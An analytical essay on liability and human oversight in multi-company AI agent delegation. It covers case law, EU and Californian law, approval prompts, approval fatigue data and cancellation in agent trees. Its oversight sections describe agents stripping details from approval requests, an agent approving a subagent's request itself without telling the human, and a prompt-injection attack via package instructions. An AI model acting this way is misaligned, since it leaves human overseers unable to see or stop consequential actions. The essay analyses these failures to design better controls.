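The simplest case involves one company and one chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. The policy on another page of the website did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

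In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

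Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, so the tribunal never found out how the system had produced its answer. A screenshot was enough to prove what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The airline's contract defence also failed because it did not produce the terms it relied on. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped it.

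Version A resembles this case when the seller asks for payment. The firm's own host placed the order, so the firm can't refuse to pay by blaming its purchasing agent. The resemblance is weaker if the firm makes a claim against the catalogue's operator. The catalogue tool returned a 50-millimetre part when asked for a 40-millimetre one, and the firm relied on that result. But the tribunal found a duty of care between a service provider and a consumer, whereas the firm is a business that accepted terms excluding all liability. Courts tend to enforce such terms more readily between businesses. Moffatt was also a dispute over 880 dollars, and the decision binds no other court.

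### Companies as agents, software as their tool

Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Both must be legal persons. Powell notes that the Restatement treats a computer program as a mere instrumentality of whoever uses it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reach the same conclusion from the consent requirement, since nobody needs a program's agreement before running it.

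A company that runs an AI agent is a legal person, however, and may be someone's legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that a company providing a purchasing agent could be the legal agent of its customer, the principal. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) examines *Mobley v. Workday*, a US discrimination case in which the employers' alleged agent is the software vendor Workday, not its screening program. According to the blog Internet Cases, a US appeals court ruled in August 2026 that when Perplexity's AI browser visited Amazon's website, the user was the person accessing the site. The decision is narrow and concerns computer-access statutes.

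If the second company was the firm's agent in the legal sense and brought in the third, the Restatement calls the third company a subagent and makes the second responsible to the firm for the third's conduct. This rule creates the link-by-link legal obligation that Bovens's account of delegation requires.

An agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. Kolt (2026) explains that this usually means the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal communicated, that the principal consents. The exception is an emergency in which the agent can't reach the principal. The manager said nothing about brokers, but authority can be implied. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an assistant receives an urgent document at 3 p.m. and is told to get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. She probably has authority to pay $150 for the most expensive courier, although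 her employer never mentioned couriers. A company that sources parts might likewise assume that a customer accepts brokers, especially if the customer's software sets no limit on handovers.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), when one AI agent passes work to another, the decisive question is whether the delegation was authorised. But the firm has a claim against the company it dealt with either way. If that company had authority to use a broker, it is responsible for the broker's conduct. If it had no authority, it breached its own duty to stay within its instructions.

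Authority matters more to the seller. The broker ordered from its own account without naming a customer, and Desai and Riedl explain that someone who contracts for an undisclosed principal becomes a party to the contract. The seller can therefore demand payment from the third company. The firm may be bound too. An undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions that limit its agent's authority to less than an outsider would reasonably have assumed, and the seller had no reason to suspect a 40-millimetre limit. The second company has more protection, at least in California, where the original agent isn't responsible to third persons for a lawfully appointed sub-agent under section 2351 of the Civil Code.

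This analysis may not apply, because the second company may not have been an agent. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that someone in a transaction may simply be a provider of services. Agency requires a right of control. The firm could set the task and the price but had no say over how the sourcing agent worked, so it looks more like a customer than a principal. Kolt also doubts that agency law will supply complete answers for AI agents. For instance, it does not settle whether a subagent should make disclosures only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human at the top of the chain.

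### What the contracts say

If the second company is a service provider, the firm's claim rests on a contract. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that almost every state has adopted, recognises contracts that electronic agents form with each other even if nobody reviewed what they did. The purchasing agent asked for a 40-millimetre pump and the sourcing agent accepted the task. A court could treat that exchange as a promise, and sourcing a 50-millimetre pump would break it.

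The harder problem is that the contract may also limit what the firm can recover. The second company might charge 60 euros for its service and limit its liability to that fee in its standard terms. If those terms apply, the firm recovers 60 euros and bears the other 4,590. Even if the third company has agreed to indemnify the second, or reimburse it for losses the broker causes, the second can claim only the 60 euros it lost. A limit in the first contract thus protects every company further down the chain, including one whose agent made the choice that caused the loss.

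The firm might try to sue the third company directly. It has no contract with that company, so it would need another ground, such as negligence. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and money spent on a useless but undamaged pump is that kind of loss.

The shape of the network affects the firm's contractual position. In version A, the firm can have a contract with the operator of every tool its host calls, while in version B it has one only with the first company in the chain. But the terms of the contracts may matter more than their number. If the company the firm contracts with in version B promised to answer for all its subcontractors, without a cap, the firm could recover the whole price from it. In version A, the catalogue operator's exclusion clause means the firm can recover almost nothing.

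Companies have to negotiate such promises, and a company can't negotiate with a partner its agent hasn't found yet. But it can decide in advance which standard terms its agent may accept. A purchasing agent that refuses to deal with companies that disclaim responsibility for their subcontractors would protect the buyer better than most of the cryptography described earlier, though it might find fewer sellers.

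### Defective software and an injured visitor

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of negligence. It mainly covers injury and damage to other property, so it would not help much with a part of the wrong size. Suppose the new pump also has a lower pressure rating than the old one, and it bursts and injures a visitor to the factory. The pump's maker is probably not liable, because the pump was sound and correctly labelled, but the visitor might argue that the software that chose it was defective.

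In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. If it is, the component-parts doctrine applies. Under that doctrine, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable when somebody else builds it into a dangerous product, unless the maker participated substantially in the integration. Srinivasan, a graduate law student writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, argues that this doctrine assumes fixed components chosen in advance. In version B, the sourcing agent chose the broker agent while the job was running, so a court would have to decide whether a developer "assembled" a product from parts it did not know about.

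The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, partly answers this question. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. A component can be intangible and need only be connected with the product. If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from the manufacturers of both the component and the product, provided that the component was within the control of the product's manufacturer. Control includes consenting to someone else connecting the component.

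The recitals, which guide interpretation, add that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible. A developer who builds a particular catalogue tool into a host would therefore be liable for a defect the tool introduces. If a developer instead lets a purchasing agent find partners through A2A, the developer probably would not be liable for a broker the agent finds. Run-time discovery thus narrows the range of companies liable for the combination, although each developer remains liable for defects in its own agent.

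The directive also lets a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. An operator may therefore keep its agent's workings hidden from other companies' agents, but it could lose the case if it withholds evidence about them from the court.

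Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. The injured visitor could therefore rely on it, but the firm could not use it to recover the price of the pump.

### One loss and several wrongdoers

Suppose the visitor's injury costs 90,000 euros, and a court assigns 20% of the fault to the firm, which fitted the pump without checking its rating, 50% to the second company, and 30% to the third, which is insolvent.

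| Rule | What the visitor can collect | Who bears the third company's 27,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 90,000 euros from either solvent company | The firm and the second company |
| Several liability only | 18,000 from the firm and 45,000 from the second company | The visitor |

Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole sum and may then seek contributions from the others, so the victim doesn't have to work out the shares. The EU's Product Liability Directive adopts this rule when several companies are liable for the same damage. Some US states limit the rule or apply it only to certain kinds of loss.

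Cooperation can also be a basis for joint liability. Under the US rule on concerted action, someone who helps another person commit a wrong can be liable for the result. *Acting with AI* (2026) uses this rule to identify what should matter when people and AI systems act together: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and departure from the assigned task. The last factor applies to the sourcing agent, which received three requirements and passed on two. But the traditional rule fits version B badly, because the companies made separate mistakes that happened to combine and had no common plan to do anything wrong.

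The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

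The statute still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and show that another person or entity was at fault. In a Californian court, the second company could not argue that its agent left out the pressure rating of its own accord, but it could argue that the firm should have read the label before switching the pump on, or that the third company's agent should have asked for the rating.

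Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the statute does not specify which company loses the defence. The wording suggests that all of them do, since each developed or used an AI system that allegedly contributed to the harm. Her criticism is stronger on dividing the damages, for which the statute offers no formula. The statute does require comparative fault to belong to a "person or entity", so a defendant can shift blame to another company but not to software.

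A more serious limit is that removing a defence does not create a claim, so the visitor still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. If all three companies had tested their agents carefully and the rating vanished through a fluke, it might be that none of them was negligent. The visitor could then lose a negligence case even if no company raised autonomy as a defence.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

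Liability law mostly applies after a loss, while the EU AI Act imposes duties in advance. The duties most relevant to delegation apply only to high-risk systems, which are AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that is part of certain regulated products or serves as a safety component in them. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

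| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | The system can record relevant events automatically throughout its life |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | The design lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| 25, value chain | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on the information, access and help that suppliers will give the provider |
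| 26, deployers | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer monitors it and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 25 also transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

The firm's purchasing agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because buying parts for a factory is not on the list of sensitive uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also clarifies that software serving only efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component. So none of the four articles would require the three companies to log the purchase or let anyone stop it.

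Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act. An employer's agent might delegate the search for candidates to a second company's agent, which asks a third company's agent to rank them. Article 25 calls for written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts. It is hard to see how a provider could comply if its agent picks the ranking service a second before using it. For high-risk uses, the Act may in effect require companies to choose their partners in advance. It does not require a central host, and it does not give the employer the ranking company's records, because a deployer has to keep only the logs under its own control.

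These duties are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk deadlines. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Parliament and Council say changes were needed partly because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the rules will cover providers anywhere in the world who place systems on the EU market.

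A breach of the Act leads mainly to fines and does not by itself give an injured person a right to compensation. It could still help that person in court, because under the Product Liability Directive a product that violates mandatory safety requirements can count as defective without further proof. The recitals mention products that lack a legally required logging function.

### Personal data and Singapore's framework

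UK and EU data-protection law has a rule for chains of companies. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and it stays fully liable to the controller for what the second processor does. This rule closely resembles the Restatement's rule on subagents.

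The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. In it, the ICO says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also expects that it will be difficult to work out who is controller and who is processor. In its announcement of the report, carried by WiredGov, the ICO links this difficulty to systems built from several companies' parts. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the report is not formal guidance.

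The pump order contained little personal data beyond perhaps the manager's name and telephone number. But suppose the firm's agent were arranging medical appointments for staff. The second company could not simply pass their details to a broker it had just discovered. If it had only a general authorisation to use other processors, it would first have to tell the firm about the broker and give the firm a chance to object, which would take longer than it takes an agent to read the broker's Agent Card. If the broker decided for itself what to do with the details, it might become a controller with its own duties to the staff, who would probably never have heard of it.

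Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is more general. It recommends that organisations limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. For systems with several suppliers, it also recommends allocating responsibilities among developers, deployers and others, including through contracts. The framework is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation. Its advice would still have helped the firm, which had never decided who within the company was responsible for a bad purchase.

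### Should the law require traceability?

Srinivasan's June 2026 post argues that lawmakers should make companies keep records that connect agents across company boundaries. Her argument has four main steps.

1. Current liability rules assume that a person authorised a particular AI system and that someone can identify its developer.
2. When agents choose one another across company boundaries, no person authorised that combination.
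3. If the harm arises from the interaction, a court can't divide fault without a record of what passed at each handover.
4. Most multi-agent systems do not keep such records, and reconstructing events afterwards is unreliable.

She concludes that regulators should require a log of every handover and a verifiable identity that ties each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to decide how liability is shared when more than one developer is involved. The options she gives are joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

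The first step overstates what the law requires. The tribunal in Moffatt did not ask who had authorised the chatbot's answer, and a contract between two electronic agents can be valid even if nobody reviewed it. The second step is true of version B, but it would be false if the companies had fixed their partners beforehand.

The third step is right about dividing fault, but a victim without complete records can still have a remedy. The firm can sue the second company on its contract without knowing that a broker exists. Courts have also helped victims who could not prove which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet struck a third man in the eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could show that the other had fired the pellet. That rule applies only when all the defendants were careless, so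 it would not cover a chain in which only one unidentified company had made a mistake.

The fourth step also fits the pump case imperfectly, because each company has its own log and the link between the logs is missing. But the evidence on how poorly organisations trace their own agents suggests that many real chains would have worse records than this one.

Even if all four steps were sound, they would justify a mandate only if companies would not otherwise keep the records. A critic can reply that strict or joint liability would give companies a reason to keep them. A company that may have to pay all the damages needs evidence to recover part of the money from the others. The rule on undisclosed principals works similarly, as Desai and Riedl explain, because personal liability gives an agent an incentive to name its principal. Such incentives work without a regulator inspecting the paperwork,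 and Srinivasan's own third proposal would create them.

The reply works better for some companies than for others. In the example of the injured visitor, we can assume that the court would split the 90,000 euros equally if there were no records.

| Company | Share without records | Share if records show who did what | Effect of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 30,000 | 18,000 | Saves 12,000 |
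| Second company | 30,000 | 45,000 | Costs 15,000 |
| Third company | 30,000 | 27,000 | Saves 3,000 |

The company most at fault benefits from having no log. The companies on either side of it can partly make up for the missing log, because their copies of the requests show that the pressure rating disappeared in between. A court could also hold missing records against the company that should have kept them, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's missing evidence. That would make it risky for the second company to destroy its log or never create one.

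Liability is a weaker incentive where victims rarely sue. If only one firm in twenty pursues a loss of 4,650 euros, a company's expected cost per mistake is about 233 euros, which may be less than it would spend on better records. Liability deters an insolvent company even less. It also gives companies a reason to keep their own records but only a weak reason to adopt the same identifiers as their competitors, and without a common identifier it may not be possible to link their logs. This is the best justification for a mandate. Lawmakers could require a shared delegation identifier and a minimum storage period for agents that spend money or affect people's rights, and let companies decide what else to record for their own defence.

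## Where a person can review or stop a decision

A shared identifier would help the firm divide up the loss from the wrong pump. The firm would rather someone had noticed the 50-millimetre inlet before the broker agent placed the order at 09:21. Both peer-to-peer and centrally orchestrated systems can give a person the chance to refuse an order, but that person may not be able to use it.

### What a reviewer needs

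A review is effective only if the reviewer has the relevant facts, enough time to consider them and the authority to refuse, and if someone can still stop or undo the action. A manager lacks the facts if she sees only a price, and lacks the time if forty other requests are waiting. A junior buyer may notice that the pump has the wrong inlet but lack the authority to overrule the manager. The finance director, reading the terms of sale a week later, has all three, but the firm can't return the pump. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, warn against treating a takeover button as proof that someone is in control.

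People can review an action before it happens (approval), while the work is under way (monitoring) or afterwards (appeal and repair). Approval can prevent a non-refundable purchase, but it also delays every good order. Monitoring avoids this delay, but the person watching has to spot the problem in time. In version B, they have 11 minutes between the request to the broker and the order.

Repair may be only partial. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that restoring files does not recall a message an agent has already sent. They also don't count a retry as recovery, since repeating a mistaken action can make matters worse. For example, if the purchasing agent repeated its order for the wrong pump, the firm might end up with two wrong pumps.

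### Review points in the two designs

In version A, the host can hold a call until the manager answers, although MCP recommends but does not require this. In version B, the purchasing agent runs on the firm's own host, which could ask her before the agent delegates. The table lists what she could see at each point if no agent further down the chain asks for approval.

| Moment | What the manager can see | Can she still stop the order? |
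|---|---|---|
| Version A, before the first call to the payment tool | Part number P-50 and the price | Yes |
| Version A, when the payment server asks about returns | The no-returns condition | Yes |
| Version B, before the purchasing agent delegates | The sourcing agent's card and her own instruction | Yes, but no agent has chosen a pump yet |
| Version B, while the task is running | The state "working" and any messages from the sourcing agent | Perhaps, by cancelling |
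| Version B, after the confirmation | The order number, price and delivery date | No |

Only version A lets her consider a specific pump before anyone buys it. She has the time and authority to stop the order, but the prompt shows a part number and a price without the inlet size she needs to decide. The firm can fix this by changing what its host displays. In version B, the firm can't make the other companies' agents show her anything unless those companies agree.

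### A request passed up the chain

An agent in version B can create a later review point by pausing its task and marking it as needing input or authorisation. According to Ghumare, the agent's client can then answer, negotiate, refuse or pass the request up. If the client is also an agent, it passes the request up by pausing its own task, so a series of paused tasks can lead back to a person.

Suppose the third company built its broker to request approval before buying anything non-returnable. At 09:20 the broker pauses its task and sends a request up the chain.

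| Sender and recipient | Request | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Broker to sourcing agent | "Approve an equivalent pump, 50 mm inlet, 4,650 euros, no returns?" | Nothing |
| Sourcing agent to purchasing agent | "Approve an equivalent pump, 4,650 euros, no returns?" | The inlet size |
| Purchasing agent to manager | "Approve a replacement pump for 4,650 euros?" | The no-returns condition and the fact that it is a different model |

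The manager approves the request, as most people would. Each agent has shortened it without writing anything false, and the broker receives a genuine approval from a person who had less information than the broker.

The second company could prevent this by having its agent forward the broker's request unchanged, but that might reveal the broker and its prices, which the company may want to keep secret. The broker could instead send a link to a page showing the full order. The manager would then have to trust a link from a company she had never heard of, which people learn not to do in security training.

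Software can also drop information even when no model rewords it. A sample response from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, concerns a missing credential and carries data for the client's software, but its readable text states only that the task needs additional authorisation. A person who saw only that text would not learn what she was authorising. In AG2, a framework for building agents, the pause reaches the calling program as an error. If a developer handles all errors alike, the program might abandon the job or try another supplier, and nobody would see the question.

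The sourcing agent could also answer the broker itself. It might reply "approved" because the price is below 5,000 euros. The broker then resumes work, the firm's own task stays in the state "working" throughout, and the manager never learns of the request. The broker may not be able to tell whether the approval came from a person, and only the second company's log would show how its agent decided.

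This is sometimes acceptable, because the second company sells expertise in sourcing parts and a customer may not want to answer every question about flanges. The broker's request also gives the sourcing agent both the manager's figure of 40 millimetres and the broker's 50, which no party had together before. Simply comparing the two would catch the mistake without involving the manager. If the agent approves anyway, the second company can no longer claim that it didn't know which pump the broker had picked. The companies need to agree in advance which questions an agent may answer alone.

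Suppose instead that the full request reaches the manager and she approves a different model after checking that it fits. By then the seller has sold its last one, and the broker finds another at the same price. A2A does not define how far an approval extends, how long it lasts or how anyone can withdraw it, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that develops open identity software for agents. AGNTCY quotes the working draft of the A2A specification, which says an agent may not treat the pause as permission. The agent also may not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's own rules, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol provides for it.

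AGNTCY proposes an approval that names the action, the resource and the task. In its example, an engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. When a specialist agent further down the chain wants to restart the payments service, the engineer sees that request next to the goal he set. AGNTCY argues that he needs both to judge the request. In the pump example, the manager would see "50 mm inlet" beside "replace pump, 40 mm inlet". However, AGNTCY acknowledges that nobody has yet linked its approval rules to A2A's pause or settled the format of the returned approval.

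### 120 delegations

These problems multiply when agents delegate widely. Suppose the first agent delegates to three others, each of those delegates to three more, and so on for four levels. The number of delegations is

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

Reviewing all 120 delegations at one minute each would take two hours, whereas the whole purchase in version B took 26 minutes. Two-thirds of the delegations (81) are at the deepest level. A request from an agent there passes through four other agents before it reaches the person at the top, so these requests are the most likely to lose details.

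A host that made 120 tool calls and requested approval for each would create the same workload, so the burden comes from the number of requests rather than from peer delegation. Separate operators can share the burden by having their staff review their own agents. Each reviewer then sees fewer requests but knows less about the job's purpose. A buyer at the third company could examine the broker's order carefully and still have no reason to question a 50-millimetre inlet.

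### When approval becomes a formality

Version A depends on the manager reading what the host shows her. The best data on whether people do this come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose host can also ask the user for permission before a tool call. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They may be reading the prompts carefully, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to occasional, larger decisions. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

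A controlled study gives stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and one prompt in each tester's session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. If one person received the 120 delegations as prompts in a single session, 70 would come after the 50th.

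Anthropic also tested a classifier, a program that checks each action in place of a person. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught 6 that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a manager spending her own budget. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that made the classifier the default for many users in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of the classifier's results. He doubts that the classifier could stop an attack in which a software package's own instructions tell the agent to run a malicious program.

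If each company in version B ran its own classifier, the third company's classifier would overlook the inlet size, as the company's human reviewers would, although fatigue would not affect it.

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but users can interrupt an agent without having watched it closely.

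That shift makes sense for code, where a developer can often restore an earlier version. It would work badly for the pump, because the firm might already have bought it by the time the manager interrupted. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and few people will watch a screen through the longest turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. In version B, the manager would have almost nothing to watch, because the agents doing the work are opaque.

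Anthropic also looked at nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and "involved" could mean anything from close scrutiny to a single click. None of the figures covers approval requests between companies' agents, where reviewers would face the same fatigue and get less information.

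### The moral crumple zone

If a dispute over the pump went to court, the host's log in version A would show that the manager approved part P-50 and accepted the no-returns condition, which looks like good evidence against her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what may happen next. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame, even if she had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

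One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, which they then had to do in an emergency. The manager is in a similar position if the agent does all the comparing and choosing and she has to judge the result from a part number.

The four conditions help to distinguish fair blame from a crumple zone. The firm can reasonably criticise her for approving the request if it was her only one that day and the screen showed "50 mm inlet". But almost anyone would have approved it if it appeared as "P-50" in the 70th prompt of the morning, and the firm should then question whoever designed the prompt and decided how many to send her. The log should therefore record her click, what the screen displayed, and how many requests came before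 this one.

A central host doesn't remove this danger and may increase it, because the host's log always records the name of someone who clicked. In version B, the manager is less responsible if nobody asked her anything. The person at risk could instead be a buyer at the third company who approved the broker's order without seeing the 40-millimetre requirement.

### What 63 public documents reveal

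Reviewers depend on controls that someone has to build, and public descriptions of agents are often vague about them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, and recorded whether a reader could tell from each one that particular functions were present.

| Function | Clearly present | Partly | Unclear | Absent | Not applicable |
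|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| A way to contest the result | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 | 0 |

Readers could see what an agent did much more easily than how anyone could stop, correct or challenge it. The sources often mentioned human review without specifying when it took place or what the reviewer would see. Checkpoints therefore received 40 partial scores, since Shi and DiFranzo required the pause to come before the consequence. The only source that described a clear way to contest a result was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

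Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A history of the agent's actions counted as a trace, but a checkpoint needed a clear position and purpose. Many of the research papers also describe agents in test environments, where there is no customer to compensate. One person did the main scoring, and Shi and DiFranzo report no completed check by a second person. They chose technically detailed sources rather than a representative sample, and they stress that undisclosed controls may exist. The counts also mix single agents with teams, so they can't show whether hosts or peers have better checkpoints.

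The audit does support a narrower criticism of the industry's emphasis on logs. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the ability to observe an agent can replace accountability if people get the evidence only when it is too late to intervene. With a perfect trace of the pump purchase, the firm would know whom to question, but the trace would not have prevented the purchase.

People who never delegated anything to an agent are in the weakest position to challenge its decisions. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of the 63 sources, but only one source offered a clear way to bring a challenge. The visitor injured by the burst pump would not know that an agent had chosen it, and could hardly ask three unfamiliar companies for a review. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own channels for being notified, contesting decisions and obtaining a remedy. A contact at the factory would help the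 visitor more than a pause button in the purchasing software.

### Reviewing fewer decisions

Reserving review for actions that are costly or hard to reverse can make it manageable. Shi and DiFranzo would also ask for review when an agent is very uncertain or when the action affects people other than the one who delegated it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, if each of the 120 delegations led to a single action, they would produce about one request, which a person could review properly. But nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, and purchasing agents probably take irreversible actions far more often.

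A harder problem is that the agent furthest from the manager may be the only one that has the information that an action is irreversible. In version B, neither agent above the broker received the no-returns condition, so a rule that existed only in the purchasing agent's settings would never take effect. The firm therefore has to send its rule down the chain with the task, for example as a limit in the agents' credentials that forbids non-returnable purchases without fresh approval.

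A limit on delegation depth reduces the number of reviews and the number of times agents can reword a request. In the example above, stopping at three levels would cut the 120 delegations to 39, and stopping at two would cut them to 12. If the firm allowed only one handover in version B, the sourcing agent, which had received the inlet size, would have to choose the pump itself. It might still ignore the size, but the size could no longer be left out of a later message.

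With a depth limit, the firm would give up the broker's contacts and prices. The limit also doesn't restrict how many agents one agent can delegate to directly, so it could still delegate to 120. An opaque agent could consult a subcontractor without reporting it, so the limit needs to be promised in a contract as well as set as a number in a token.

### Stopping work that has already spread

In version A, the host can stop a job by making no more calls, though it can't recall an order it has already sent. In version B, the manager must rely on cancellation, which under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* applies to one task at a time. If the purchasing agent cancels its task with the sourcing agent, the sourcing agent must separately cancel its own task with the broker. If the sourcing agent marked the first task as cancelled but left the second running, the manager could believe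 the job had stopped while the broker went on to buy the pump.

Small failures add up in a large tree. Suppose an agent passes on a stop signal 95% of the time, independently at each delegation. A signal sent to the 120 agents would reach, on average,

3(0.95) + 9(0.95)² + 27(0.95)³ + 81(0.95)⁴ ≈ 100

About 20 agents would keep working. Repeating the cancellation signal helps if the failures are lost messages, but not if an agent's developer never wrote the code to forward it. Repeating it is safe because, under the specification, cancelling twice has the same effect as cancelling once.

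With short-lived credentials, a lost message stops an agent instead of leaving it running, because the agent must renew its permission to continue. But with the same 5% failure rate, each round of renewals would wrongly stop about 20 agents unless they could retry. Short-lived credentials therefore suit a spending agent better than one controlling a factory's cooling system, where a sudden stop might cause damage.

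A person can prevent harm without stopping every agent if they can block the action that would cause it. For example, a bank that enforces a shared spending limit for the agents could also block their payments. The agents could still compare pumps, but they couldn't pay for one through the bank. Like the spending limit, this block fails when the broker buys on its own credit.

After the order, the remaining options are refund, replacement and compensation. A completed A2A task can't be cancelled or receive further messages, so the firm would have to open a new task to complain, or telephone someone.

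### A named owner

Each company should name a person responsible for its agent's conduct and put a working contact on the Agent Card, so that the firm knows whom to call. That person should have the power to pause the agent and authorise a refund, but doesn't have to review every action. At the second company, the responsible person might spend an hour a week examining cancelled orders and complaints, notice that inlet sizes are often missing, and have the developers make the agent forward every measurement.

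An agent's owner should be someone who can change the system. If a firm names a manager as the owner of its purchasing agent but lets only the IT department change the approval screen, she will be held accountable when the agent orders a pump with the wrong inlet size, even though she can't make the screen show that size.
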